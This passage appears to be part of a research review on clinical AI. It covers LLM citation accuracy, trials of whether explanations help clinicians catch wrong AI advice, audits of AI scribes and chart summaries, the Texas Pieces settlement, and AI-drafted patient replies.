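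*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about any citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for the decision at hand. When models cite from memory, the source often doesn't exist. Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Med-V1*, had GPT-4o and GPT-5 answer 40 medical questions with references. When the models used common journal styles, the researchers could match between 45% and 83% of the references to an article in PubMed, the main database of medical research. When asked for PubMed article numbers, the models gave numbers that all existed but mostly belonged to the wrong articles. For one claim about skin moisturisers, GPT-5 gave the number of a paper on imaging in keyhole surgery.

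Jin and colleagues used Med-V1, a small model trained to compare claims with abstracts, to check the references that did match. In the journal styles, it found no support for 45% to 53% of GPT-5's claims, about the same as for GPT-4o. It also found no support for 46% of 57,000 cited statements from published clinical guidelines. Many of the statements it marked as unsupported probably do have support, because Med-V1 reads only the title and abstract, and the supporting detail may be in the full paper. When two reviewers checked 100 guideline citations that Med-V1 had marked as contradicting their claims, they confirmed 32. The result for GPT-5 therefore probably overstates how often its genuine references failed to support its claims.

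Search helps models find sources for their claims, but they still often fail. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) tested whether models could find the original sources of 659 clinical claims. OpenAI's o3 included the correct source in its top ten suggestions for 27% of the claims, and CaBot, a system with a literature database, did so for 54%. SourceCheckup, an automated audit that Kevin Wu and colleagues published in 2025, checked whether the web pages models cited supported their medical statements. At least half of the responses were not fully supported. Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's individual statements were unsupported.

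A link to a long guideline also leaves the reader to find the relevant sentence. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could instead quote the exact words that support each claim. They gave 14 models sections from four heart and diabetes guidelines and 222 questions answerable from those guidelines. Software checked whether each quotation was genuine, and another model judged whether it supported the claim. On a sample of 70 cases, that model's judgments agreed closely with those of two human reviewers.

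| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims the quotation fully supported | Claims supported after a search of the same sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

The larger models almost never invented a quotation. Their errors were mostly claims that went slightly beyond what the quotation supported. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks' gestation. The quotation supported the drug, dose and purpose, but did not include the starting date. A busy clinician could easily see the matching dose and assume the rest matched too.

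This looks fixable, at least for the stronger models, because most of the missing evidence was in text they had already received, as the last column of the table shows. Explicitly telling the models to support every part of a claim also improved most of their scores. But the conditions were favourable, since every question had an answer in the guidelines. Zhang and colleagues expect that performance could be worse when the guidelines don't contain the evidence.

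### Revealing a process and supporting a claim

None of these citation tests measures faithfulness. A model could produce a recommendation from memory and attach a suitable quotation afterwards, and a reader could not tell. This does not matter for checking the recommendation. If the San Diego summary had linked to the cardiology note, a reader could have seen that the stenosis was severe, regardless of how the model came to call it moderate.

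Readers can therefore look at the source a citation points to, but they cannot observe the reasoning a rationale describes. A rationale can still contain facts they can check. For example, they can check a statement that the patient takes no blood thinners against the medication list, whether or not it influenced the model. Clinicians can use a rationale as a list of claims to verify, but they cannot safely treat a sensible argument as evidence that the model reached its answer sensibly.

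Citations do little to expose a bad reason for an acceptable-looking answer, which is where rationales are supposed to be most useful. For example, a guideline might allow either medication or behavioural therapy for a patient with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, and a model might suggest therapy alone because the record gives the patient's race. A cited passage endorsing therapy would fully support that advice, and only rerunning the case with the race removed would expose the bias.

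A claim can also match its source and still be wrong for the patient, for instance because the guideline is out of date or concerns a different group. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) gives some evidence of how useful citations are for spotting errors in practice. Three physicians per question judged the sources that CORA, an AI assistant, cited for its answers to 192 questions. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found at least one source supportive, and 65.8% when they did not. Those percentages correspond to 24 wrong answers, 13 without a supportive source and 11 with at least one. A physician who looked harder only at the 38 answers without a supportive source could have caught just over half of the errors. The citations may be even less useful than this suggests, because a physician who already doubted an answer may have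 been quicker to judge its sources unsupportive.

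## Experiments on whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

Few studies compare how often clinicians catch wrong AI advice with and without an explanation. Many include deliberately wrong advice but give everyone the same kind of explanation, or vary the explanation but measure only whether clinicians trust the tool more. Several of the studies closest to making this comparison suggest that explanations make clinicians more willing to follow advice, which helps only when the advice is right.

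### Highlights on chest X-rays

Jabbour and colleagues published an early large test of whether explanations help clinicians catch model errors in *JAMA* in December 2023. Regulatory guidance had called for explanations as a defence against these errors, but nobody had established that they worked. The researchers recruited 457 hospital clinicians (physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants) in 13 US states and gave them short written cases. Each case described a patient with acute respiratory failure and included a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

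The clinicians first assessed two cases without AI, with a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. They then assessed six more with predictions from a model, which were systematically biased in three of the cases. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

| Model | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
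|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, explanations recovered 2.3 points of the loss (the table's figures are rounded), which could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. This does not show that explanations are useless, because the interval includes a recovery of more than half of the loss. But *JAMA*'s readers could fairly conclude that explanations are no cure for a biased model, and *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions that reviews earlier trials, describes the result in similar terms.

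The explanations were image highlights rather than text. A highlight marks the part of an X-ray that influenced the prediction, but it gives no reason that a clinician could dispute. Written explanations do give reasons, so they might expose more errors, but they might also be more persuasive when they are wrong.

### Cited sources in the CORA study

Chanda and colleagues tested their assistant, CORA, in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, published in August 2026. CORA searches guidelines and a textbook for passages relevant to a dermatology question, and Meta's Llama-4 Scout then writes an answer that cites them. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. They first answered alone. Then they saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, rated whether each passage supported the answer,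 and kept or changed their own. The invitation did not mention that some of CORA's answers would be wrong.

With CORA, the 46 physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Only one physician did worse with CORA than without it.

Because everyone answered before seeing the advice, both of the reliance measures that Schemmer and colleagues proposed can be calculated. Physicians were initially wrong and CORA right in 171 decisions, and they adopted CORA's answer in 110 of them, so relative AI reliance (RAIR) was 64.3%. They were initially right and CORA wrong in 48 decisions, and they kept their own answer in 31, so relative self-reliance (RSR) was 64.6%. Both rates varied greatly with how the physician had rated the citations.

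| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted right advice (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Resisted wrong advice (RSR) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, compared with two of 25 when no citation did. Apparent support made physicians more likely to follow both correct and wrong advice, and slightly worse at telling them apart. They followed correct advice 26 percentage points more often than wrong advice without apparent support, and 12 points more often with it.

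The published counts imply that the physician's first answer and CORA's answer were both wrong in another 44 decisions, which RSR leaves out, so CORA was wrong in 92 altogether. Physicians were right in 48 of those 92 before they saw CORA's answer and in 31 afterwards, so their accuracy on these decisions fell from 52% to 34%, while their overall accuracy rose by nearly 12 points.

Physicians would have scored even higher by copying CORA. In the 219 decisions where only the physician or only CORA was right at first, physicians finished with the right answer in 141. Copying CORA every time would have given 171 right answers. A hospital that judged the tool by average accuracy would have some reason to tell its physicians to stop checking CORA's answers, which would reduce the catch rate to zero.

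This study's figures for wrong advice come from 23 and 25 decisions, so they are imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals for RSR (17% to 53% and 79% to 100%) do not overlap, so a real difference is likely, but its size is uncertain.

A bigger problem is that the researchers did not assign support at random. Physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those it had already convinced may have read the passages generously. In that case, the persuasion would have caused the rating, rather than the reverse. The study also had no arm without citations, so it cannot show whether a bare answer would have misled physicians more or less often. Some physicians may have changed their answers simply because they had a second chance to think.

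Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would settle much of this. Researchers would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, only match their topic, or contradict them, and would include answers with no citations. Until someone runs it, the study is good evidence that physicians treat apparent support as a reason to agree, but weaker evidence that adding citations causes harm.

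### Physicians with training in AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. The physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three vignettes.

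Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points. The physician's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages cover all six vignettes, but the flawed advice contained errors on only three, so the loss on those three was probably larger. Physicians could choose whether to consult the model, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% did.

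The trial had no arm without explanations. Both groups received the same kind of text, differing only in its errors, so the trial can't show whether the explanatory parts helped or hurt. It also can't show whether the course helped, since everyone had taken it. It does show that physicians were still vulnerable to automation bias after a fairly serious course, which is discouraging for the European AI Act's provision that overseers should remain aware of that bias.

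### Written explanations against highlights

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested written explanations and highlights in the same experiment. The participants were 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each assessed 80 images, 20 under each of four conditions: the AI's finding alone, with highlights, with a written explanation, and with both. The AI was right 70% of the time. Its explanations came from a vision-language model that the researchers trained on sentences from real radiology reports.

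Three radiologists rated how much correct information each explanation contained, separately from whether the AI's finding was right. The distinction matters because an explanation may describe an X-ray quite accurately and still accompany the wrong diagnosis.

Across all the images, participants were about equally accurate in all four conditions. When the AI's advice was wrong, those who saw only a written explanation were less accurate than those who saw highlights (by 6.2 points) or both (by 7.3). The clearest harm compared with no explanation occurred when the advice was wrong but the explanation contained a lot of correct information, where a written explanation made participants 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI.

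The pattern suggests that visibly bad explanations help clinicians catch errors. In one example, the AI wrongly suggested a collapsed area of lung and gave poor explanations, which helped participants reject the finding. In another, it wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, but the radiologists had rated the explanations highly and participants tended to agree with the finding. A developer who improves the factual quality of explanations may therefore remove a clue that helps clinicians catch some errors.

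The experiment also produced one of the better positive results. When explanation quality matched the advice (a good explanation for a right finding or a poor one for a wrong finding), text and highlights together raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation and by 7.1 points over text alone. Perhaps participants could compare the text with the highlighted region and notice when the two didn't match. But these figures combine right and wrong advice, so they don't measure how often participants caught errors, and developers can't ensure that wrong answers come with poor explanations.

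Participants liked the written explanations best. They also thought the model with highlights was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the same classifier produced the findings for both. A hospital that chose the explanation format its doctors preferred could easily pick the one that misled them most.

### Step-by-step reasoning and lists of diagnoses

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared three ways of presenting GPT-4's diagnoses in a randomised experiment with 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without GPT-4. The others saw its output as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis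 with step-by-step reasoning. The group shown the first format is a reasonable, though imperfect, comparison group without explanations.

Step-by-step reasoning gave the best accuracy, 12.2 points above working alone and 7.2 points above the nearly bare diagnosis. The researchers conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures for wrong diagnoses support that claim only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list.

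| What the radiologist saw | Model's accuracy | Followed a wrong diagnosis | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 25–31% | 69–75% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| Five diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% for the first one listed | 63–80% | 20–37% |

(The ranges cover wrong diagnoses with correct and incorrect explanations. The catch rate here counts any diagnosis that differed from the model's first choice, even if the radiologist's own was also wrong.)

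Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning rejected its wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a minimal explanation. Their higher accuracy must have come largely from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned step by step, and from radiologists being more willing to accept its correct diagnoses. When the diagnosis was correct but the explanation contained mistakes, radiologists accepted the diagnosis 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 81.2% of the time with a minimal explanation.

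Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the explanation format from the effect of the advice's quality. When they kept only the cases in which the advice was right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage, though they point out that this removes cases where the advice mattered most. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a regression that controlled for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. The format may well improve accuracy, but there is little evidence that it improves the rate at which clinicians catch errors.

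That comparison is also fragile. The model was wrong in only five, four or seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format, and these were not always the same cases. A few unusually convincing errors could have changed the percentages considerably.

The poor result for lists is more striking because doctors learn to list alternative diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete, which discourages a physician from thinking of a sixth. This casts some doubt on the FDA's 2022 guidance, which encouraged developers to offer several options.

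### Advice that leaves more to the physician

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) found something similar with treatments. They expected that less directive advice would limit over-reliance by making physicians reason for themselves. Their system compared a patient with similar past patients and estimated the risk of death under 12 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. It was not a language model.

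The researchers first checked the system's recommendations against the records of 6,928 patients. Overall, following the recommendations was associated with better outcomes than the original clinicians' decisions, but not for some kinds of complex patient. A document reporting the system's average performance would have been accurate but misleading about these patients, with whom physicians most wanted help.

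They then gave each of 228 critical care physicians up to six of these difficult cases, with AI advice on all but one. They randomly assigned the form of the advice: one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or up to three options to avoid. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment in advance.

| Advice | Physicians' choices that were optimal | Optimal choices if they had always followed the advice |
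|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians given one recommendation did significantly better than those given options to avoid. None of the three groups differed significantly from physicians without AI, so the 56.3% is encouraging but doesn't prove that the advice helped. The study varied only how far the advice narrowed the physicians' choices. No arm explained a recommendation or deliberately withheld an explanation.

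Physicians given a poor recommendation often moved to a neighbouring treatment, such as a slightly different amount of fluid, rather than accepting or ignoring the recommendation. These neighbouring treatments were optimal far more often than those further away. A catch rate that counts only outright rejection would miss these corrections. But physicians also chose the exact recommended treatment more often than they would have unaided, and the increase was about as large for poor recommendations as for good ones.

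The lists fared worse. Physicians defaulted to the treatments listed as options to consider, regardless of quality, and avoided good treatments that the system had wrongly listed as options to avoid. Some found the options confusing or frustrating, and Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that a simple recommendation left them more attention for the patient. One physician reported thinking longer because it felt as if someone was watching and judging the decision. That feeling could improve oversight without an explanation.

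### Explanations that argue against the answer

Most explanations support the AI's answer, so naturally they persuade people. A counter-explanation gives reasons why the answer might be wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that in earlier experiments, counter-explanations reduced over-reliance compared with supporting ones. The paper tested showing counter-explanations when a user's trust was high, to interrupt the habit of accepting whatever appeared, and found that this also reduced over-reliance.

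This is the most promising of these ideas because it targets the right behaviour. The risk is that a good argument may also persuade people to reject a right answer. If clinicians override even a few more right answers, that could cancel the gain in accuracy, as in the first section's invented example. One way to limit this risk is to present the arguments when a clinician's trust is high, although a hospital would need some way to detect that.

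Contrastive explanations are a milder version that compares the AI's answer with an alternative, ideally the one the user probably has in mind. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people who saw contrastive explanations accepted wrong advice about as often as those who saw one-sided ones. The researchers think this happened because, whenever the simulated AI was wrong, the alternative was even worse, so users sensibly chose the AI's answer. The approach might work if the alternative were sometimes right, but a system that could reliably identify the right alternative would have given it as its answer.

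Some participants committed to a choice before they saw the contrast, which should have made them think harder, but their over-reliance was also similar. They then read an explanation of why their own choice was inferior to the AI's, and the researchers suspect its persuasiveness cancelled the benefit of deciding first.

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to change in the input for the output to change. The Court of Justice of the European Union suggested something similar for automated credit decisions. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested versions that gave either a single changed value or a range of values. Only the ranges significantly increased people's reliance on the AI compared with no explanation, and the effect disappeared when the display hid important facts about the case. This result is ambiguous for oversight, because greater reliance helps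 only if people rely on the right outputs. But it is a good sign that the effect depended on people seeing those facts, since this suggests that they were comparing the explanation with the case.

### More trust, without evidence of more catches

Developers often say that explanations are meant to build trust, and several experiments have measured trust. In *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026), 30 urologists compared ChatGPT with UroBot, a chatbot that cites guideline passages and shows previews of them. They rated UroBot's sources as verifiable 84% of the time, against 35% for ChatGPT, and trusted UroBot more. UroBot also gave correct recommendations more often (73% against 50%), so it deserved more trust. But it was still wrong in about a quarter of cases, and the ratings did not measure whether the urologists would have noticed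 those errors.

A randomised trial of 356 clinicians, summarised by OpenTrain AI, found a larger change in trust in AI treatment recommendations. When the system broke a recommendation into separate claims and linked each one to a guideline, the share of clinicians expressing trust rose from 26.9% to 66.5%. More traditional forms of transparency had smaller effects. Links for each claim should make checking easier, so some of this trust may be well founded. The trial's main measure can't establish that, because a clinician who checked every link and one who was impressed by the number of links could give the same rating.

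*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports trust in correct and incorrect output separately. The researchers compared a version of OpenAI's o3 whose tool use physicians could verify with a version that only reasoned. Physicians distrusted correct output 4.6% of the time with the tool-using version and 52.9% of the time with the reasoning-only version. They trusted incorrect output 23.9% and 27.4% of the time, respectively. The significance test combined the two kinds of mistake, so nearly all of the improvement may come from physicians accepting more correct answers, which benefits patients but does not make physicians better at catching errors.

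### Which kinds of explanation raised the catch rate

No format in these clinical experiments clearly raised the catch rate above that of a bare answer.

| Explanation | Arm without it? | Clinicians' handling of wrong advice | Other effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image highlights (Jabbour and colleagues) | Yes | Small improvement, possibly chance | Slightly higher accuracy with a good model |
| Text about an X-ray (Kayser and colleagues) | Yes | Worse when the text contained many correct facts | Participants' favourite |
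| Text plus highlights (Kayser and colleagues) | Yes | Better than text alone | Higher accuracy when explanation and advice matched in quality |
| Step-by-step reasoning (Spitzer and colleagues) | Nearly | About the same | Higher accuracy |
| List of five diagnoses (Spitzer and colleagues) | Nearly | Much worse | No clear gain in accuracy |
| Cited passages (Chanda and colleagues) | No | Worse when a citation seemed supportive | Higher accuracy with CORA as a whole |
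| Claim-by-claim links (OpenTrain AI) | Yes | Not among the reported results | Much higher trust |

Better explanations could still change this. In the CORA study, physicians who saw no support for a wrong answer nearly always kept their own, so a citation that reliably looked unsupportive when the answer was wrong would be an excellent warning.

Higher accuracy still benefits patients, who are better off when a physician drops a wrong diagnosis because a model explained the right one. CORA's physicians corrected far more of their own mistakes than they introduced. The evidence supports the claim that explanations help clinicians accept good advice. There is much less evidence that they help clinicians reject bad advice, which is how regulators usually justify them.

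### From vignettes to wards

Vignettes probably make checking look better than it is in practice. The AI in them makes errors much more often than a good product would, so participants have more chances to become suspicious. In the Pakistani trial, the AI was wrong in half of the relevant cases for the group given flawed advice, and in Kayser and colleagues' study it was wrong on 30% of the images. A clinician who sees one error in 20 outputs, or one in 200, has less reason to keep checking.

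Experiments can also force participants to read the sources. The physicians in CORA had to rate every citation before they could continue, and the software highlighted the relevant sentences for them. In a clinic, they could accept the answer without opening any sources.

Written explanations also slowed Kayser and colleagues' participants from 36.0 to 42.8 seconds per image, a small delay for one patient that adds up over a full list. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested the effect of time pressure on 28 pathology experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images. The experts worked alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. Half of the images in each session had a time limit.

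In about 7% of cases, an inaccurate AI estimate led an expert to abandon a correct initial estimate. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate, and the experts relied more on the AI. No group saw explanations, so the experiment does not show whether an explanation would have reduced that reliance or whether hurried experts would have ignored it.

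In other respects, clinicians may be better placed to catch errors in practice than in experiments. They can examine the patient, read the full history, ask a colleague and wait for another test, which gives them more ways to notice an error without an explanation. *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, which reports simplified experiments on how physicians learn from evidence that contradicts an AI, notes that real decisions draw on several sources of information and often involve more than two possible actions. The researchers did not tell participants whether the AI was experimental or validated, and they think participants probably assumed it was validated and free of errors. A hospital could correct that assumption if it had a document about the model and its staff had read it.

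The percentages from these experiments therefore do not transfer to a ward. Comparisons between formats transfer somewhat better because both groups in an experiment faced the same artificial conditions, but they apply only to clinicians who look at the explanation. In nearly all of these experiments, clinicians chose a diagnosis or a treatment, and in several they answered before seeing the AI's advice. The results are therefore less informative about chart summaries, which physicians often read before forming a view.

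## What audits of language models in clinical use have found

Audits of tools in everyday use could settle much of what the experiments leave open, because they cover busy clinicians and errors that nobody planted. But most published audits either count the errors in a model's drafts or measure how heavily clinicians edit them. They rarely match the edits to the errors, so they cannot show what share of the errors clinicians catch. In the best-documented programme, in Kenya, the model checked the clinician's work rather than the other way round.

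### Visit notes written from recorded conversations

An AI scribe drafts the clinical note from the audio of a visit, and the clinician edits and signs it. The clinician can check the draft against their memory of the visit and, in some products, a transcript.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot at UC Davis Health in California. In the summer of 2024, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of the drafts. The 5.3% rate of serious errors in the first section's example comes from this pilot.

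| Problem in the draft | Share of notes | Share of notes where it was serious |
|---|---|---|
| Left out something the physician would have included | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Stated something that nobody had discussed | 11.5% | 2.5% |
| Misattributed or wrongly included something from the visit | 9.3% | 1.4% |
| Could lead to unfair treatment of a vulnerable group | 1.1% | 0.6% |

One draft told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Another wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes.

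The physicians were assessing their own notes, so errors they overlooked were not counted. The true error rates may be higher than the reported ones, and nobody can use the reported rates to calculate what share of errors the physicians caught. The hospital had also asked the physicians to look for errors, unlike in an ordinary clinic.

The vendor separately measured how much physicians had edited 960 of the notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) untouched. If serious errors were as common in the untouched notes as in the assessed ones, about eight untouched notes entered the record with a serious error. Physicians may have left the notes alone because the notes were correct. Taylor and colleagues did not link the edits to the errors, but they are now examining whether the vendor's figures track physicians' ratings.

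Many edits do not correct errors, as the pilot's figures illustrate. The ear, nose and throat specialists gave perfect scores to all 26 drafts they assessed, yet they changed a median of 34% of the words in the notes that had editing data. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, an interview study, one clinician complained that the drafts were "too wordy and paragraphy".

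A transcript is the closest thing to an explanation that an AI scribe provides, but Taylor and colleagues do not mention physicians using one. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products and found that all of them left content out of their notes. Most of the transcripts were accurate, but those from four products often had repeated or missing words, which could make them slower to consult later.

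Neither memory nor a transcript helps much if the clinician misunderstood the patient. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* reports a simulation in which researchers inserted 20 interpreter errors into mock consultations. One scribe carried 11 of them into the note and the other carried 12. Of the ten errors that mistranslated the patient rather than the clinician, one scribe repeated eight and the other repeated all ten. A clinician who doesn't speak the patient's language would remember the interpreter's version, so the note would look right.

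Other hospitals have relied on self-assessment too. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians in one medical group audited a random selection of their own notes and considered the scribe safe, provided that someone reviewed every note before submission. That condition needs evidence. *From authoring to editing* argues that this safeguard requires a competent reviewer and a review that actually happens, and that published research addresses neither. *For the record* found that checking removed most of the significant errors, but it studied speech recognition, which mishears words without rewriting the conversation.

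### Summaries of patients' records

The San Diego audit of Epic's chart summaries, described in the first section, found that missing information was the main complaint. Kahl and colleagues think some omissions may have occurred because the model could take in only a limited amount of text and never received the necessary notes. They expect similar results at other hospitals because the vendor gives them all the same standard prompt. They conclude that physicians may need a way to trace a summary back to its source data, and should treat the summary as a starting point when time is short.

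Only the physicians who rated those summaries looked for errors. No second reviewer compared every summary with the full chart, so the audit's count includes only the problems those physicians reported. The share of summaries missing something important could be considerably higher.

*Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* describes a summariser in the outpatient clinics of a large academic health system, where clinicians may spend close to 80 minutes a day reading charts. The evaluation used time measurements and clinicians' feedback. Both matter to a hospital deciding whether to buy the tool, but a shorter reading time doesn't show that a summary is complete, because leaving out a drug allergy would also make it quicker to read.

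Two studies outside routine care tested summaries that clinicians could verify. In *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, clinicians could click on a sentence to see its source passage. They gave the design a mean usability score of 86 out of 100 and said it made checking easier, but they opened the source only when they felt they needed to. Checking selectively is sensible, but it helps only with sentences that seem suspicious, and the wrong grade of stenosis in San Diego probably would not have.

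*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* found the opposite problem. Physicians answered questions about a chart with or without a summary, and the summary saved no significant time. Their comments suggest that some of them ignored the summaries completely after noticing small inaccuracies, yet all of them said they would be likely to use the tool in practice. A physician who stops using a summary after one mistake protects the patient from its errors, but the hospital then pays for a tool that provides no benefit.

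### The Pieces settlement

The Texas attorney general took the most prominent official action over the accuracy of clinical summaries, using consumer protection law against Pieces Technologies. The Dallas company sells software that drafts summaries and notes inside the hospital record. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that at least four major Texas hospitals used it and that the company had generated more than 5.4 million inpatient summaries. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, Pieces told hospitals that the product drafted these documents for doctors and nurses "so they don't have to".

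Pieces advertised a rate of under 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations and fewer than one in 100,000 for "severe" ones, which are the same rate. A buyer would need definitions to know how the two categories differ and whether the company was counting summaries, sentences or something else.

Hallucination rates differ greatly depending on whether they are counted per sentence or per note. A study by Asgari and colleagues, cited in the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), found hallucinations in 1.5% of sentences, 44% of them serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. At that rate, if errors fell independently, a 20-sentence note would contain at least one hallucination 26% of the time (1 − 0.985²⁰).

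A rate as low as the one Pieces advertised is also very hard to verify. To be 95% confident that fewer than one output in 100,000 contains a severe error, an auditor would have to check about 300,000 outputs and find none. The auditor would also have to catch nearly every severe error, since missing a handful would change the result. No hospital could do this by having a few physicians rate summaries between seeing patients.

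Ken Paxton, the Texas Attorney General, alleged that the figures were probably inaccurate and might have broken the state's law on deceptive trade practices. The two sides agreed on an "assurance of voluntary compliance", which they filed in court in late August 2024, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024). It included several undertakings by Pieces:

- Its advertising must clearly explain what its accuracy measures mean. Kelley Drye notes that Pieces can instead have a third party substantiate them.
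- It must not make false or misleading statements about its products, as another law firm, Baker Donelson, reports.
- It must make sure that hospital staff know how far they should rely on the software, according to Legal Newsline.

Pieces denied wrongdoing, said it had stated its hallucination rate accurately, and complained that the Attorney General's press release misrepresented the agreement. Healthcare Dive reports that the agreement involved no money. The company told HIPAA Journal that the agreement would last five years, though the state could end it after one if asked.

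The settlement did not establish how often the summaries were wrong, so neither side's position on the rate has been proved. Its value lies in the first undertaking, because a hospital that knows how a severe hallucination is defined and what the rate's denominator is can at least test the claim on its own records. ONC's model cards were also meant to include measured performance, but a developer could mark much of it as unavailable. In Texas, the company came under pressure because it had advertised a rate, and a more cautious company could presumably avoid that pressure by not advertising one.

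It is hard to tell staff how far to rely on the software, because a nurse can't use an overall accuracy figure such as 99% to decide which parts of a summary to check. Useful advice would name the parts to check every time, such as drug doses, and would be based on an audit of where errors occur.

### Drafted replies to patients

The clearest measure of how often physicians catch errors in AI-drafted messages comes from a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025). Twenty primary care physicians reviewed 18 messages with AI drafts, four of which contained a planted inaccuracy or a potentially harmful omission. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the errors. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that, for each faulty draft, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to fix the problem, and 35% to 45% sent the draft unedited.

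Seven to nine physicians sent each faulty draft unedited, and 13 to 15 left the error in, so between four and eight must have edited each draft and still sent the error. An audit that treated every edited message as reviewed would have counted those messages as successes.

All but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error, according to Medical Economics, yet 75% considered the drafts safe. The percentages are imprecise because the study had only 20 participants and four faulty drafts. Physicians may take less care with a fictional patient, but these participants may also have been warier than usual, as in the vignette experiments, because more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty.

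Audits of real messages measure whether clinicians use AI-drafted replies. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* counted 35 studies of these replies published between 2023 and 2025, most of which used simulated or de-identified messages. In the live pilots, few clinicians used the drafts, and those who did nearly always had to edit them. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports that clinicians in the Dutch hospital described in the first section took 153 seconds to reply when they kept a good part of the draft and 157 seconds when they wrote from scratch. Clinicians who used the drafts may have spent that time checking them carefully, which would have benefited patients, or reading long drafts and changing their tone.

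*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used audit logs, which the record software keeps automatically, to track how 75 professionals at a large New York health system used AI-drafted replies to patient messages. They used the drafts 19.4% of the time, and changes to the prompt raised use from 12% to 20%. The software drafted a reply to every incoming message, including the 80% that nobody answered. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports a total of more than 55,000 messages and says clinicians could start from the draft, start from scratch or use their usual reply screen.

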